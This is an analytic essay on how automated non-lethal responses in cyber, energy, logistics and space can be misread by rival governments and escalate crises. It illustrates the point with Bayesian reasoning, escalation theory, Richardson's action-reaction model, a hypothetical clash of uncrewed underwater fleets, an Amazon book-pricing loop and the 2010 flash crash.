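# Crisis escalation from automated non-lethal responses in cyber, logistics, energy and space

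## What counts as an automated non-lethal response, and how crises escalate

Computers now block network traffic, disconnect power lines, reroute supplies and steer satellites without a person's approval. Their designers do not intend these acts to hurt anyone. But in a crisis between armed states, a rival government may interpret such an act as an attack or preparation for one, and respond.

Suppose two neighbouring states, A and B, have navies facing each other in a disputed strait. Their power grids are connected, and a data link carries readings between the two control rooms. A defensive program at A's grid operator classifies some commands on that link as malicious and cuts the link within milliseconds. Nobody in A's government ordered the cut or knows of it yet. B's control room stops receiving readings from A. The cause could be a failed router, a precaution, or A separating its grid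 before an attack, and B's leaders have to decide which while their ships are at sea. The parts of this invented case are realistic. Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026), in *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, point out that a smart grid may need to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds to prevent cascading failures, and that a neighbouring state may perceive the resulting disruption as hostile.

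### Automated responses and their levels of autonomy

An automated response is an action that a system takes under rules or learned judgement set in advance, with no person approving it at that moment. People still exercise authority through the design, by choosing the sensors and rules and deciding what the system may act on. The definition excludes software that drafts a response and waits for an analyst to confirm it.

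That boundary is less clear than it looks, because a person who approves everything adds very little. In 2003, early in the Iraq War, US Army crews operating Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The crews had the final authority to fire, but *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) recounts that they trusted incorrect signals from their automated radar, and that Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question".

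Systems also differ in how much of their behavior their designers specify in advance. The simplest follow fixed rules, such as opening a breaker when the current passes a set value or dropping traffic from an address on a list. Engineers have relied on these if-then systems for decades, including in airliner autopilots and nuclear power plants. Horowitz and colleagues find that they are dependable in predictable settings but often perform poorly in novel ones, and a crisis is likely to be novel.

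Adaptive systems learn what normal activity looks like and adjust their responses to the context, within limits that people set. An agent has more discretion. It assesses the situation, picks one of several permitted responses (isolating a machine, rerouting traffic, blocking a source, feeding an intruder false information), carries it out and uses the result to adjust later assessments. This discretion makes diplomacy harder because a government can tell a rival only what an agent may do, whereas it could in principle say exactly what a fixed rule will do.

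Yazdinejad and colleagues reported in July 2026 that fixed-rule automation is in ordinary use and adaptive responses are emerging in constrained settings, while fully agentic defence remains "largely conceptual or early stage". Later publications show movement towards agentic defence, but not how many operators are using agents. *One does not simply defend agentically*, a September 2026 post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes agentic defence as having potential that defenders have yet to realise. Microsoft's *Autonomous AI Cyberattacks* presented a reference design in November, but this shows little more than that a large vendor is promoting the approach.

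Attackers are adding to the pressure for faster responses. Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, reported on 3 December that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had described intrusions across government and critical infrastructure and was urging advance authorization of containment. Such authorization can remove one of the pauses in which someone might have reconsidered.

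The escalation problem does not depend on agents, however, because a fixed rule would have been enough to cut the link between A and B. Speed is also an old concern. *Complexity and Emergence in Ultra-Tactical Cyberspace Operations* (Caton, 2013) treated automated replies to cyberattacks as operations beyond human perception and intervention. "Machine speed" is now the usual name for a pace too fast for a person to review each step before it happens.

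### Why non-lethal does not mean harmless

A non-lethal response is one not designed to injure or kill, such as blocking, disconnecting, jamming, rerouting or manoeuvring. The term describes the purpose of the response, which can still cause deaths. If a protection system disconnects part of a city from the grid, the hospitals there switch to generators, which sometimes fail to start and which need more fuel if the outage lasts. Patients who depend on ventilators at home may have only a battery. Deaths from such an outage would be indirect, but that might not matter much to the government whose citizens died.

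A military force that loses its communications is physically unharmed, but its commander can no longer receive an order to hold fire and may not know whether headquarters is silent or destroyed. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton, 2020) describes an extreme case in which a nuclear-armed state that fears for its communication links might delegate launch authority to lower commanders ahead of time, and one of them might then mistake a local communications failure for an attack. Dual-use systems, which serve both civilian and military users or both conventional and nuclear forces, make it harder to predict who will lose which services.

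Where the response takes effect also matters. Country A cut a link at its own end. Other defences reach into the opponent's computers, which specialists call active defence. Lin (2012), in *Escalation Dynamics and Conflict Termination in Cyberspace*, uses the term to cover both neutralising a hostile operation and penalising whoever launched it, and warns that the penalised party may see the response as an offensive act. Both kinds of response are non-lethal, but a government will find it much easier to explain a cut at its own end.

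### Escalation, thresholds and crisis stability

The most useful definition of escalation comes from *Dangerous Thresholds* (Morgan, Mueller and colleagues, 2008), a study that the RAND Corporation carried out for the US Air Force after several war games had escalated in ways that surprised the players. It defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. If B regards the severed link as a grave step, the crisis has escalated, even if A does not see it that way.

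A threshold is a point, such as the first physical damage or the first death, beyond which a state responds differently. Both sides recognise some thresholds, above all the use of nuclear weapons, but one side may not notice a threshold that matters greatly to the other. In 1995, during NATO's air campaign against the Bosnian Serb Army, planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for an air-defence target solely because the missiles suited the job. Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders interpreted the first use of cruise missiles as a major escalation. Of the historical cases in the study, this is probably the closest to an automated response, because planners chose the missiles on technical grounds and the opponent saw a political message in the choice.

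Governments do not settle some thresholds until someone crosses them. Morgan and colleagues observed in 2008 that American analysts could not predict with certainty how their own government would react to the deliberate destruction of US satellites, and that leaders might not know until it happened. Publishing a list of red lines is therefore only partly useful.

States also exploit thresholds by staying just below them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Gray Zone Attacks Against U.S. Allies and Partners* describes a strategy of weakening adversaries without crossing the line that would compel a military response. The targets include energy and logistics companies. After a few years of such attacks, a government has some reason to doubt that a blank screen is only a technical fault.

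Morgan and colleagues picture escalation as climbers crossing a treacherous mountainside, with the worst outcome at the bottom. They prefer this to the common image of a ladder, such as the strategist Herman Kahn's 44-rung version of 1965, because states can escalate without meaning to and nobody can fall up a ladder. *Back to the Brink*, from the Hague think tank HCSS, counts a conflict's move into another place, time or domain as horizontal escalation. The cut between A and B would qualify, because it extended a naval standoff to the power grid.

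Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first or fears that the other will. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in 1960, in a line Horowitz and colleagues quote, that the nuclear balance is stable only when neither side's first strike can destroy the other's ability to strike back. Acton adds that fear of a first strike is enough to undermine stability, even if it is unfounded. A non-lethal act threatens crisis stability most when it appears to weaken the other side's ability to retaliate, for instance by blinding a warning sensor or cutting a command link.

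### Four types of escalation

Morgan and colleagues distinguish three mechanisms, and Lin adds catalytic escalation.

- **Deliberate escalation:** a state crosses a threshold on purpose because it expects to gain, as Germany did in the First World War when it began unrestricted submarine warfare to strangle the British economy.
- **Inadvertent escalation:** a state acts deliberately but does not expect the other side to see a line crossed, as when United Nations forces drove into North Korea in 1950 and China entered the war.
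- **Accidental escalation:** nobody in authority intended the act, as when German bombers hit London by mistake on 24 August 1940 and Britain raided Berlin the next night, which contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz.
- **Catalytic escalation:** a third party provokes two others into conflict, as in Lin's hypothetical case where C attacks A under B's apparent authorship and A retaliates against a bewildered B.

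The Korean case also shows how hard it is to locate a threshold even afterwards. Historians long assumed that the approach to the Yalu River had provoked China, but later work on Chinese records suggests that the threshold was the 38th parallel, much further south. Many Cold War thinkers considered catalytic nuclear escalation unworkable, but Johnson (2021), in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, argues that digital technology has made it more plausible.

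Automated responses fit this scheme awkwardly, because the people responsible chose a rule rather than the particular act. Sorting them by cause seems best. If A's program detected real malicious commands and acted as its designers intended, any escalation that follows is inadvertent. If it misclassified harmless traffic, the escalation is accidental. If C planted the commands to make the program react, the escalation is catalytic. A's leaders might also have ordered the cut and blamed the software, which would make the escalation deliberate. B's screen goes blank in all four cases, so B cannot tell from that alone which one occurred.

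Separating the types is useful because they call for different remedies. Threats of punishment may deter a deliberate step but don't prevent a malfunction. Clear thresholds reduce inadvertent escalation, and reliable equipment and firm rules reduce accidents. Morgan and colleagues add that the remedies can conflict, because measures that deter an enemy may make accidents more likely.

Horowitz and colleagues know of no accidental war, and the essay *Wars Are Not Accidents* finds few conflicts that began without policymakers' authorization. The count depends a little on definitions. The American Revolutionary War began at Lexington in 1775 after someone fired a shot that neither commander had ordered, though the shot did not cause the war. There is clearer evidence that accidents have widened wars than that they have started them. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, raise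 the possibility that automated self-defence, including automatic replies to cyberattacks, could in effect delegate the start of an armed conflict to a machine, although no war is known to have begun that way.

### From trigger to repetition

A crisis of this kind passes through up to five steps:

1. **Trigger.** A sensor registers an intrusion, a fault, an approaching object or a false signal.
2. **Automatic act.** The system blocks, disconnects, reroutes, jams or manoeuvres.
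3. **The rival's reading.** The other government, or its own software, forms a view of what the act was and who meant it.
4. **The rival's answer.** It may protest, wait, raise its alert level or retaliate.
5. **Repetition or stop.** The answer becomes a new trigger, or somebody breaks the sequence.

The first two steps may take milliseconds. The third can take hours if people do it, and A's own leaders may spend those hours finding out what their system did. Acton expects a state that already fears cyberattack to assume the worst about ambiguous signs during a crisis. He adds that false alarms can also arise because operators who would be blamed for an internal failure have a motive to call it an attack. Whether a crisis escalates therefore depends as much on the setting as on the act. Healey and Jervis (2020) make a similar point about cyber capabilities in general in *The Escalation Inversion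 and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*. They propose that researchers ask how these capabilities lead to escalation under particular geopolitical conditions, instead of whether they do.

Once an exchange begins, it tends to reinforce itself. According to HCSS, this is because not losing becomes a goal in its own right, even where the original stakes were low. Stopping usually requires a person with enough time to doubt. In 1983 a Soviet satellite warning system reported five incoming American missiles with the highest confidence. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, put the odds that the strike was real at about even and reported a malfunction, so the sequence went no further than the warning. Automation can remove the time for such doubt. Horowitz and colleagues call this tight coupling, where one action directly causes the next with little time or opportunity for anyone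 to intervene. If B's answer is also automatic, the two systems can react to each other before a person in either government has assessed the situation.

The same five steps can occur in four domains. In cyberspace, defensive programs block traffic and isolate machines, often in response to probing that may not come from the rival. In energy, protection equipment disconnects lines and generators to prevent damage, and the effects can cross borders through connected grids. In logistics, software redirects fuel, parts and vehicles to meet expected demand, and this can look to outsiders like mobilisation for war. In space, satellites change orbit or jam signals to protect themselves, and observers on the ground may struggle to tell an evasive move from an approach.

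## How a rival government reads an act that no person ordered

When the readings from A stop, B's engineers can quickly tell that the link is dead but not why, so B's leaders have to infer A's purpose from the circumstances. Theories of signalling and misperception, many of them from the Cold War, describe how governments make such inferences and where they tend to go wrong. Most of these theories assume that a person chose the act.

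### What an observer can and cannot see

B can judge the act by five things: its effect, its timing, its target, any pattern it belongs to, and the political context. The effect is weak evidence, since B's screen goes blank whatever the cause. Timing seems more telling, since a link that fails during a naval standoff looks like part of the standoff. But the coincidence can also be innocent, because operators are likely to tighten their defensive settings when tension rises, which makes their software misfire most often when neighbouring states are already most suspicious.

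The target matters because a rival government will consider whether an attacker would want to hit it. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) writes that states pay special attention to acts they think a state content with the existing order would not take. A new transport route, for example, alarms the neighbours more if it has no commercial value. He also notes that weapons and strategies that depend on surprise are almost always offensive. An automatic disconnection comes without warning, as a surprise attack would, but only because a warning would take too long.

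A pattern of incidents can also mislead. A faulty rule misfires every time the same input recurs, so the rival government's analysts may count each result of a single programming error as a separate provocation.

B cannot observe whether someone in A's control room ordered the act, because the outage would look the same either way. Even if B's spies had broken into A's network and found the defensive program, they would have learned only that it could have acted without an order.

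### The same outage in peacetime and in a crisis

Bayes' rule shows how much the political context can matter. It takes the probability of a hypothesis before some evidence arrives (the prior) and gives the probability afterwards (the posterior), using how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true and if it were false. Let H be the hypothesis that A is hostile, meaning that it intends to harm B now, and let O be the outage:

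P(H | O) = P(O | H) × P(H) ÷ [P(O | H) × P(H) + P(O | not H) × P(not H)]

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that an outage has a probability of 0.6 if A is hostile and 0.05 if it is not. In peacetime, B's analysts start with a prior probability of 0.01 that A is hostile, and the outage raises it to 0.006 ÷ (0.006 + 0.0495), or about 0.11. In a crisis they start from 0.2, and the same outage raises it to 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.04), or 0.75. Their reasoning is sound both times, but in the crisis it leads them to conclude that A is probably hostile.

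Whether B should respond also depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do. Suppose that waiting does B an amount of harm L if A is hostile, and that responding does harm N if A is not. B does better to respond when P × L is greater than (1 − P) × N. At a posterior of 0.11, L has to be more than about eight times N. At 0.75, L only has to exceed a third of N. Jervis made the same point in words in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), writing that leaders who lean towards suspicion may be judging that needless tension would do less harm than trusting an enemy.

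Automation mainly changes the 0.05 figure. If automatic disconnections became common enough to raise it to 0.2, the posterior probability in the crisis would fall from 0.75 to 0.43.

| Illustrative case | Prior | Chance of outage if not hostile | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Crisis | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Crisis, automatic disconnections common | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.43 |

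If government B knows how often its neighbour A's software cuts things off, it should be calmer when this happens. But B may not know, and may still be using a figure from before A installed the software. Frequent false alarms would also make a real attack harder to recognise.

A second outage would raise the peacetime posterior from 0.11 to about 0.59 if it were independent of the first, but would barely change it if one faulty rule caused both. B has no easy way to tell which is the case.

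The calculation also does not give the probability that A's leaders ordered the cut. The 0.75 is the probability that A means harm, and a hostile government can have faulty software too.

### Signals that nobody sent

Governments that cannot talk freely still bargain through their actions. Schelling (1980) calls this tacit bargaining in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, and argues that it works through focal points, which are outcomes that stand out to both sides. He tried the idea on informal groups of volunteers. In one puzzle, 40 people each claimed a share of $100 without consulting their partner. They knew that both partners would get nothing if their claims added up to more than $100, and 36 of them asked for $50. In another, players took the role of two commanders who wanted to avoid a clash and each had to choose a line on a map for their troops. Most players on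 both sides chose the river, and the other 15 drew 14 different lines.

Schelling concludes from this that tacit limits in war have to differ from the alternatives in kind, not just in degree. The combatants of the Second World War could settle on "no gas" without negotiating, whereas "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom.

Tacit coordination doesn't require anyone to send a message. The players coordinated on the river on the map even though nobody had put it there as a signal. So B has no reason to stop looking for a signal just because nobody in A meant to send one, and an automatic act can breach a tacit limit as fully as a deliberate act can.

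In the example, both sides had probably come to expect that the dispute would stay at sea. A's program acted on the grid because it found the suspicious commands there, but B sees A acting outside the strait. Schelling warns that retaliation away from the place of the provocation can amount to "a kind of declaration of independence", because the other side can no longer tell what limits the retaliator has in mind. He adds that states may respect a rule partly because they may not find another in time once somebody breaks it.

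Automatic acts can also obscure the signals that governments send deliberately. In one of Schelling's puzzles, two players with incomes of $100 and $150 had to divide a tax bill without talking, and most divided it in proportion to income. When he added details about family size and spending habits, the extra information obscured this subtler cue, and most players fell back on an even split. If A's navy holds its ships behind a certain line as a gesture of restraint, B may miss the gesture while A's software is blocking traffic and tripping breakers for unrelated reasons.

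### Why harm looks like purpose

Jervis's 1968 article lists fourteen hypotheses about how leaders misread one another, a subject he developed in his 1976 book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. Two of the hypotheses bear directly on automated acts. The first is that leaders tend to see a rival's behavior as more centralised, disciplined and coordinated than it is. The second is that when an act injures or threatens them, they tend to believe it was meant to. Together, these tendencies make it natural for officials in B to assume at first that A's government cut the link to hurt them, even if they know how poorly their own ministries coordinate.

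His closest historical parallel is the dispute between the United States and Germany over Samoa in the late 1880s. Both governments were trying to settle it, but their agents on the islands behaved provocatively. Each government tended to assume that its own agents were following instructions and that the other side's behavior was official policy, so each grew more suspicious. A defensive program is much like those agents. A's leaders will assume, perhaps wrongly, that it did what they installed it to do, and B's leaders will assume that it did what A's leaders wanted.

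Physical effects can also go beyond what anyone intended. Jervis draws on George Quester's study of the first eighteen months of the Second World War, when Germany and, to a lesser extent, Britain wanted to limit their bombing. The limits failed partly because both air forces were less accurate than they believed, so neither government understood what its raids were doing on the ground. An operator similarly misjudges the effects of its own action if it thinks its software has isolated one substation when the fault has spread into B.

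Some governments may be more prone to these errors than others. In a footnote, Jervis cites Nathan Leites's research for the view that Soviet leaders seemed to believe nothing was accidental. A leader who believed this about A would put the chance of an innocent outage near zero, so the posterior in the Bayes example would be close to 1 whatever the prior.

A is likely to make the opposite mistake. Jervis argues that when people are not hiding their intentions, they assume others can see what they intend. A's officials know that they ordered nothing, so they may not think it urgent to explain. A similar misunderstanding occurred inside a single government before Pearl Harbor. Washington warned General Short, the army commander there, to expect "hostile action", meaning an attack from outside. Short was preoccupied with sabotage and thought the warning was about that.

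Jervis offered these as hypotheses and illustrated them with cases. The cases show that such errors happen, but not how often, and historians probably write more about misreadings that ended badly than about accurate readings that led to nothing. His claim that leaders overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it deserves the most caution, because he gives Chamberlain's misjudgement of Hitler as an example of a different error.

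### The security dilemma inside networks

In the cases so far, B has seen a threat where none exists, but a defensive act can also make a rival less safe in fact. Jervis's 1978 article argues that this problem, called the security dilemma, affects many of the steps states take to protect themselves. The navy Britain needed to protect its shipping also endangered German colonies and trade, whatever Britain intended.

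The dilemma is mildest when defensive measures look different from offensive ones, because peaceful states can then recognise each other. Jervis concedes that they often look alike. He writes that criminals as well as policemen can use bulletproof vests, and that Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences to cover the battlefield. Likewise, A's disconnection protects the grid from an intruder, but a careful aggressor would also disconnect shortly before striking, so that B could not hit back through the shared link.

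Attack and defence are even harder to tell apart in computer networks. Buchanan (2017), in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, argues that two states that mean each other no harm, but do not trust each other, will often find it prudent to break into each other's systems. A review in Lawfare summarizes the reasoning. An attacker has to enter a network well in advance to prepare a cyber weapon. A defender who wants the best protection also has to enter foreign networks, to see what attacks are coming. States therefore intrude whenever they can, but treat intrusions against themselves as threatening.

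The second step is the least obvious. In an interview with Sebenius (2017), Buchanan called it striking that hacking is so useful for defence. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Cybersecurity Dilemma* gives an example from the documents leaked by Edward Snowden. The US National Security Agency got into the computers that Chinese operators were using to launch intrusions, and found the operators' tools and data on past victims and future targets. The purpose may have been defensive, but Buchanan thinks victims who discover such an operation are unlikely to see it that way.

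His argument is about intrusions that people plan. It barely applies to an automatic program that only cuts a link at its own end, but it applies fully to one that follows an intruder back into B's network. B would find foreign code in an important system and could not tell whether it was there to watch or to destroy, and A's leaders might not know it was there at all. In the ordinary security dilemma, a government can at least weigh the alarm it will cause before it acts. With an automatic program, it can do so only when it sets the program's limits, perhaps years before the crisis.

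### Why "the machine did it" is hard to believe

A can tell B that the software acted alone, but a guilty government would say the same. In the Bayes example, if A is equally likely to say this whether or not it is hostile, the statement is not evidence either way and the posterior stays at 0.75.

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. Leaders can tie their hands by making a public commitment that domestic audiences will punish them for abandoning, or sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops. In his model, leaders do not bluff with either kind, so a rival can believe the signal.

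The theory implies that B may misread an act that nobody ordered. Cutting the link costs A money in lost electricity trade, and B may take that loss as proof of resolve, though the inference is sound only if somebody chose to accept the loss. A loses nothing by later denying that it meant to cut the link, so B has grounds to give more weight to the accidental cut than to the denial.

A could make its explanation more believable by doing something that a hostile government would be reluctant to do. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that A would restore the link within an hour with probability 0.9 if it were not hostile and 0.3 if it were. If the link returned within the hour, B's probability that A is hostile would fall from 0.75 to 0.5. Opening the program's logs to B's engineers might lower it further, but the logs would expose A's defences, and A could have altered them. A's leaders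 may also not yet know what happened, and if they issue a confident denial and then have to correct it, B will find their next denial harder to believe.

In the 2010 article *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Trager disputes the idea that costless statements, or "cheap talk", are uninformative. In his model, such statements can change what each side believes about the other's intentions when a threatened state can do more than stand firm or back down. It might, for example, mobilise or drain the resources of the state threatening it. In his simulations, this kind of diplomacy makes conflict less likely. He also finds that war can occur because resolved states choose not to communicate when doing so would have avoided it.

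This is a good reason for A to telephone the other side, but it probably adds more credibility to threats than to reassurances. Making a threat is risky because it invites the other side to prepare, whereas a reassurance invites it to relax, which is what an attacker would want.

The effect of even a costly signal depends on who receives it. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) ran a survey experiment with members of the Israeli parliament and found that tying hands and sinking costs both changed their assessments of resolve. How credible the legislators found the signals varied with their foreign policy dispositions, but not with their military or political experience. The experiment tested signals of resolve, and reassurance may work differently. Still, the results suggest that A's explanation could satisfy one government in B but not its successor.

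Even if B fully believed A's account, it could still hold A responsible, because people in A wrote the rule and switched it on. How the law treats an honest mistake is a separate question.

### An excuse that both sides can use

The same ambiguity can also help keep the peace, because B's leaders can use the excuse without believing it. Suppose they have promised their public to answer any attack. If they call the outage an attack, they must respond or face the domestic backlash that Fearon describes, but the promise does not apply if they call it a malfunction. Schelling argues that a side that gives ground needs "an obvious place to stop", or its rival will expect it to keep retreating. The rule "we do not retaliate against equipment failures" gives B such a place, because B can let this incident pass without committing itself to let the next attack pass.

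Whether B can safely hold back depends on how much it would lose by being wrong. Jervis argues that states able to survive a surprise attack can wait to see what the other side does, and need not act at the first ambiguous sign of menace. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could take a relaxed view of disturbances on the Continent because it would have time to stop an aggressor who had shown his intentions, while Austria, with strong powers on every side, could not. B is in Britain's position if an outage only dims some suburbs. If the outage cuts off its missile forces, B is in Austria's position, and it becomes dangerous to keep up the polite pretence that the outage was a malfunction.

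The excuse of a malfunction is most useful when the stakes are lowest, as they are for a large share of automated acts. It becomes less effective with repetition, because B's leaders would find a third "malfunction" in a month hard to explain to their own parliament. A hostile government that saw the excuse succeed would also have a reason to use it as cover for deliberate acts.

### When the reassurance itself may be forged

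All of this assumes that B knows the message came from A, but American officials now doubt that leaders can take such things for granted. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, told a symposium in Honolulu in August 2026 that simple AI tools were eroding military and civilian leaders' confidence in digital information. Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* quotes him on fakes that his staff made as pranks, which outsiders probably could not have told from the real thing. A US military counter-intelligence official told the outlet that "every source of information will become increasingly suspect", and described synthetic voices and cloned faces good enough to fool people who know the real person.

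These officials were talking about deception in general, and none of them described a forged message between governments in a crisis. Bradley also credited AI with speeding up intelligence work, which helps analysts get at the truth. But what the officials said about deception applies to A and B. A video call from A's defence minister used to be good evidence at least of what A's government wanted B to believe. If a third party could fake the call, a true reassurance is less convincing even when nobody has forged anything. B's hardliners also gain an argument for ignoring a genuine call.

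Visible acts should then count for more than words. The return of A's readings would be an obvious one to look for, but those readings are digital too. Bradley said he expects attacks by AI agents and that the US government was working to protect its data against them.

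## What happens when opposing automated systems react to each other

In the example so far, software in A acts and people in B interpret the action. If B's systems also respond automatically, the exchange can escalate without anyone misreading the other side's actions, because each program only has to follow its own rule.

### Two underwater fleets

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, describes a hypothetical case in an article on how international law treats mistakes by automated defences. Two states, A and B, have each deployed armed underwater vehicles with no crew or remote pilot. A's vehicles detect B's just outside A's territorial sea.

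| Step | What happens | The rule behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A's vehicles move slowly closer and use active sonar, which sends out sound and listens for the echo | Collect information on the other vehicles' signatures and weapons |
| 2 | B's vehicles jam the sonar with noise | Jam any adversary's active sonar |
| 3 | A's vehicles fire warning shots near the source of the jamming | Treat jamming as hostile |
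| 4 | B's vehicles fire missiles and sink all of A's vehicles | Defend against anything that shoots in their direction |

Each rule is easy to defend by itself. A coastal state has good reason to identify what is moving near its waters, and jamming only disrupts sensor readings. Deeks cites a US naval handbook for the view that warning shots are not a use of force, and few navies would build an armed vehicle that ignored incoming fire. Deeks doubts the third rule most, because jamming is not very threatening and A's vehicles tried no milder warning first. She also thinks B could reasonably regard shots in international waters as hostile. But even a critic of the third rule would not guess from the rule alone that A would lose its vehicles by following it.

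Both states had tested their vehicles in conditions they believed were realistic, but they had built and trained them separately, and neither expected to meet another uncrewed fleet. A's tests could have shown that its vehicles fire warning shots when jammed, and B's tests could have shown that its vehicles return fire. Only a test of the two fleets together would have revealed the sinking. A crewed ship would probably have turned away at step 3, because its captain would have understood the warning shots. Deeks points out that an uncrewed vehicle may not interpret such shots correctly.

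This gap is hard to close through testing. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, observes that competitors are unlikely to share their algorithms, and that an adversary who can predict a system's behavior can exploit it. A could publish its rule about jamming to deter B, but B could then use jamming to provoke A into firing whenever B wanted an incident.

The case is hypothetical, but according to *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), many drones and other weapons already have fully automated engagement modes.

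### A simple model of action and reaction

In Deeks's case the acts change in kind at every step. In a simpler exchange, both sides repeat the same kind of act with more or less force. The mathematics for this is about a century old. Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began trying to describe the causes of war in equations while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, reviews what later researchers made of them. With Greek letters for two of the constants, the equations are:

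dx/dt = ky − αx + g

dy/dt = lx − βy + h

Here x and y are the two countries' levels of arms. The constants k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, α and β measure how much cost and fatigue hold each country back, and g and h stand for grievances that exist whatever the level of arms. In *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, Richardson (1951) calls this way of treating large groups of people "a caricature".

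An exchange between two programs can be modelled more simply, in rounds. Suppose a single number measures the severity of each act. A answers with a times the severity of B's last act, and B answers with b times the severity of A's. A full round, in which each side answers once, multiplies severity by ab, so after n rounds:

S(n) = S(0) × (ab)^n

Severity grows if ab is greater than 1 and falls toward zero if it is less. This is Richardson's condition in another form. If the grievances in his model are zero, A stops adding arms when x = (k/α)y, so k/α corresponds to a, and l/β to b. His arms race grows without limit when kl is greater than αβ, which is the same as ab > 1.

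If A responds to each action with 1.2 times its severity (a = 1.2) and B responds with 0.9 times (b = 0.9), B's responses are always milder than the actions that prompted them, and its government could honestly call its system restrained. But ab is 1.08, so severity grows by 8% a round. It doubles in about 9 rounds (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.08) and rises tenfold in about 30. In this model, speed determines whether anyone has time to stop the escalation, but not whether it happens. The tenfold rise takes about a month at one round a day, which is long enough for diplomats to meet, but about half a minute at one round a second.

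Escalation can occur even if neither side wants to outdo the other. Suppose each system is set to match the other's last act exactly but overestimates that act's severity by 4%. Then a and b are both 1.04, and severity again grows by about 8% a round.

Even when ab < 1, the exchange can settle at a high level of severity. If A's software also adds a fixed amount g of unprovoked activity every round, for instance through false alarms, the severity of A's acts settles at g ÷ (1 − ab). When ab = 0.9, that is ten times g, which may be enough to cross a threshold even though the exchange is mathematically stable.

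Smith notes that three states can be unstable together even when each pair is stable. Suppose each state's software responds with 0.6 times the combined severity of the others' last actions. Between two such states, each response is weaker than the action before it, so the exchange fades. If three states start at the same level, each receives twice that level from the other two and responds with 1.2 times it, so severity grows by 20% at every step. Engineers who tested the systems only in pairs would not see this escalation.

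The model has a mixed record of describing real arms races. Smith reports that most surveys of the research find limited evidence that military spending follows stable equations of this type. The model fitted India and Pakistan better from 1962 to 1997, but the relationship seems to have broken down at about the time both went nuclear. Spending can also grow steadily on both sides because of pressures inside each country, without either side reacting to the other.

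Richardson wrote that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". This seriously limits the model as a theory of governments, but a program does follow fixed rules without deliberating. The model may therefore suit automated systems better than the arms races it was made for, provided both sides' acts can be measured on one scale.

### A book about flies for $23 million

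Two booksellers once reproduced this model almost exactly, by accident. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen (2011) describes how a researcher in his lab went to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book from 1992. Used copies on Amazon started at $35.54, but the two new copies were priced at more than $1.7 million each.

Eisen worked out the sellers' pricing rules by watching the page. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of a seller called bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Together the two multipliers come to about 1.268, so both prices rose by about 27% a day. On 18 April, bordeebook's price peaked at $23,698,655.93. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. A climb from about that level to the peak would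 have taken 51 daily rounds, or about seven weeks.

Both rules made commercial sense. A seller who undercuts a rival by a few cents will be the cheapest on the page. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book and relied on its good customer ratings to attract a buyer. If so, it would have needed a margin to cover the cost of buying a copy elsewhere. Either rule would have worked against a competitor with a fixed price. Like B in the model, profnath always went lower than the other side, but this did not slow the climb much.

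The exchange ended when somebody noticed it. Prices had changed slowly enough for an outsider to predict the next one, and the exchange probably did no harm because buyers were unlikely to pay millions for a textbook.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Stock-trading programs produced a much faster and more damaging loop. The official account is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, written by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the two main US market regulators.

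According to the report's executive summary, the market was already nervous that day about European debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to target 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the contracts sold. It finished in 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of that size had taken the same company more than five hours.

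High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell in fractions of a second, probably bought the first batch and soon began to sell it on. Their trading raised the volume, and the fund's program responded by selling faster. The price fell about 3% in the four minutes from 2:41. Then the high-frequency programs began passing contracts back and forth among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. Under the 9% rule, this trading alone would have required the fund's program to sell about 2,400 more contracts. The price fell another 1.7% in those 14 seconds.

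At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers halted trading in the contract for five seconds. The Institute for Financial Markets (2011) attributes the halt to a widening gap between the prices buyers offered and sellers asked. The exchange had designed the mechanism to keep a falling price from triggering stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once a price drops to a given level. During the pause, some of the selling pressure eased and buyers came back, and the price steadied and then rose. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were climbing. It was following the same rule that had helped drive the price down, but the rule did little visible damage once the other traders were behaving differently.

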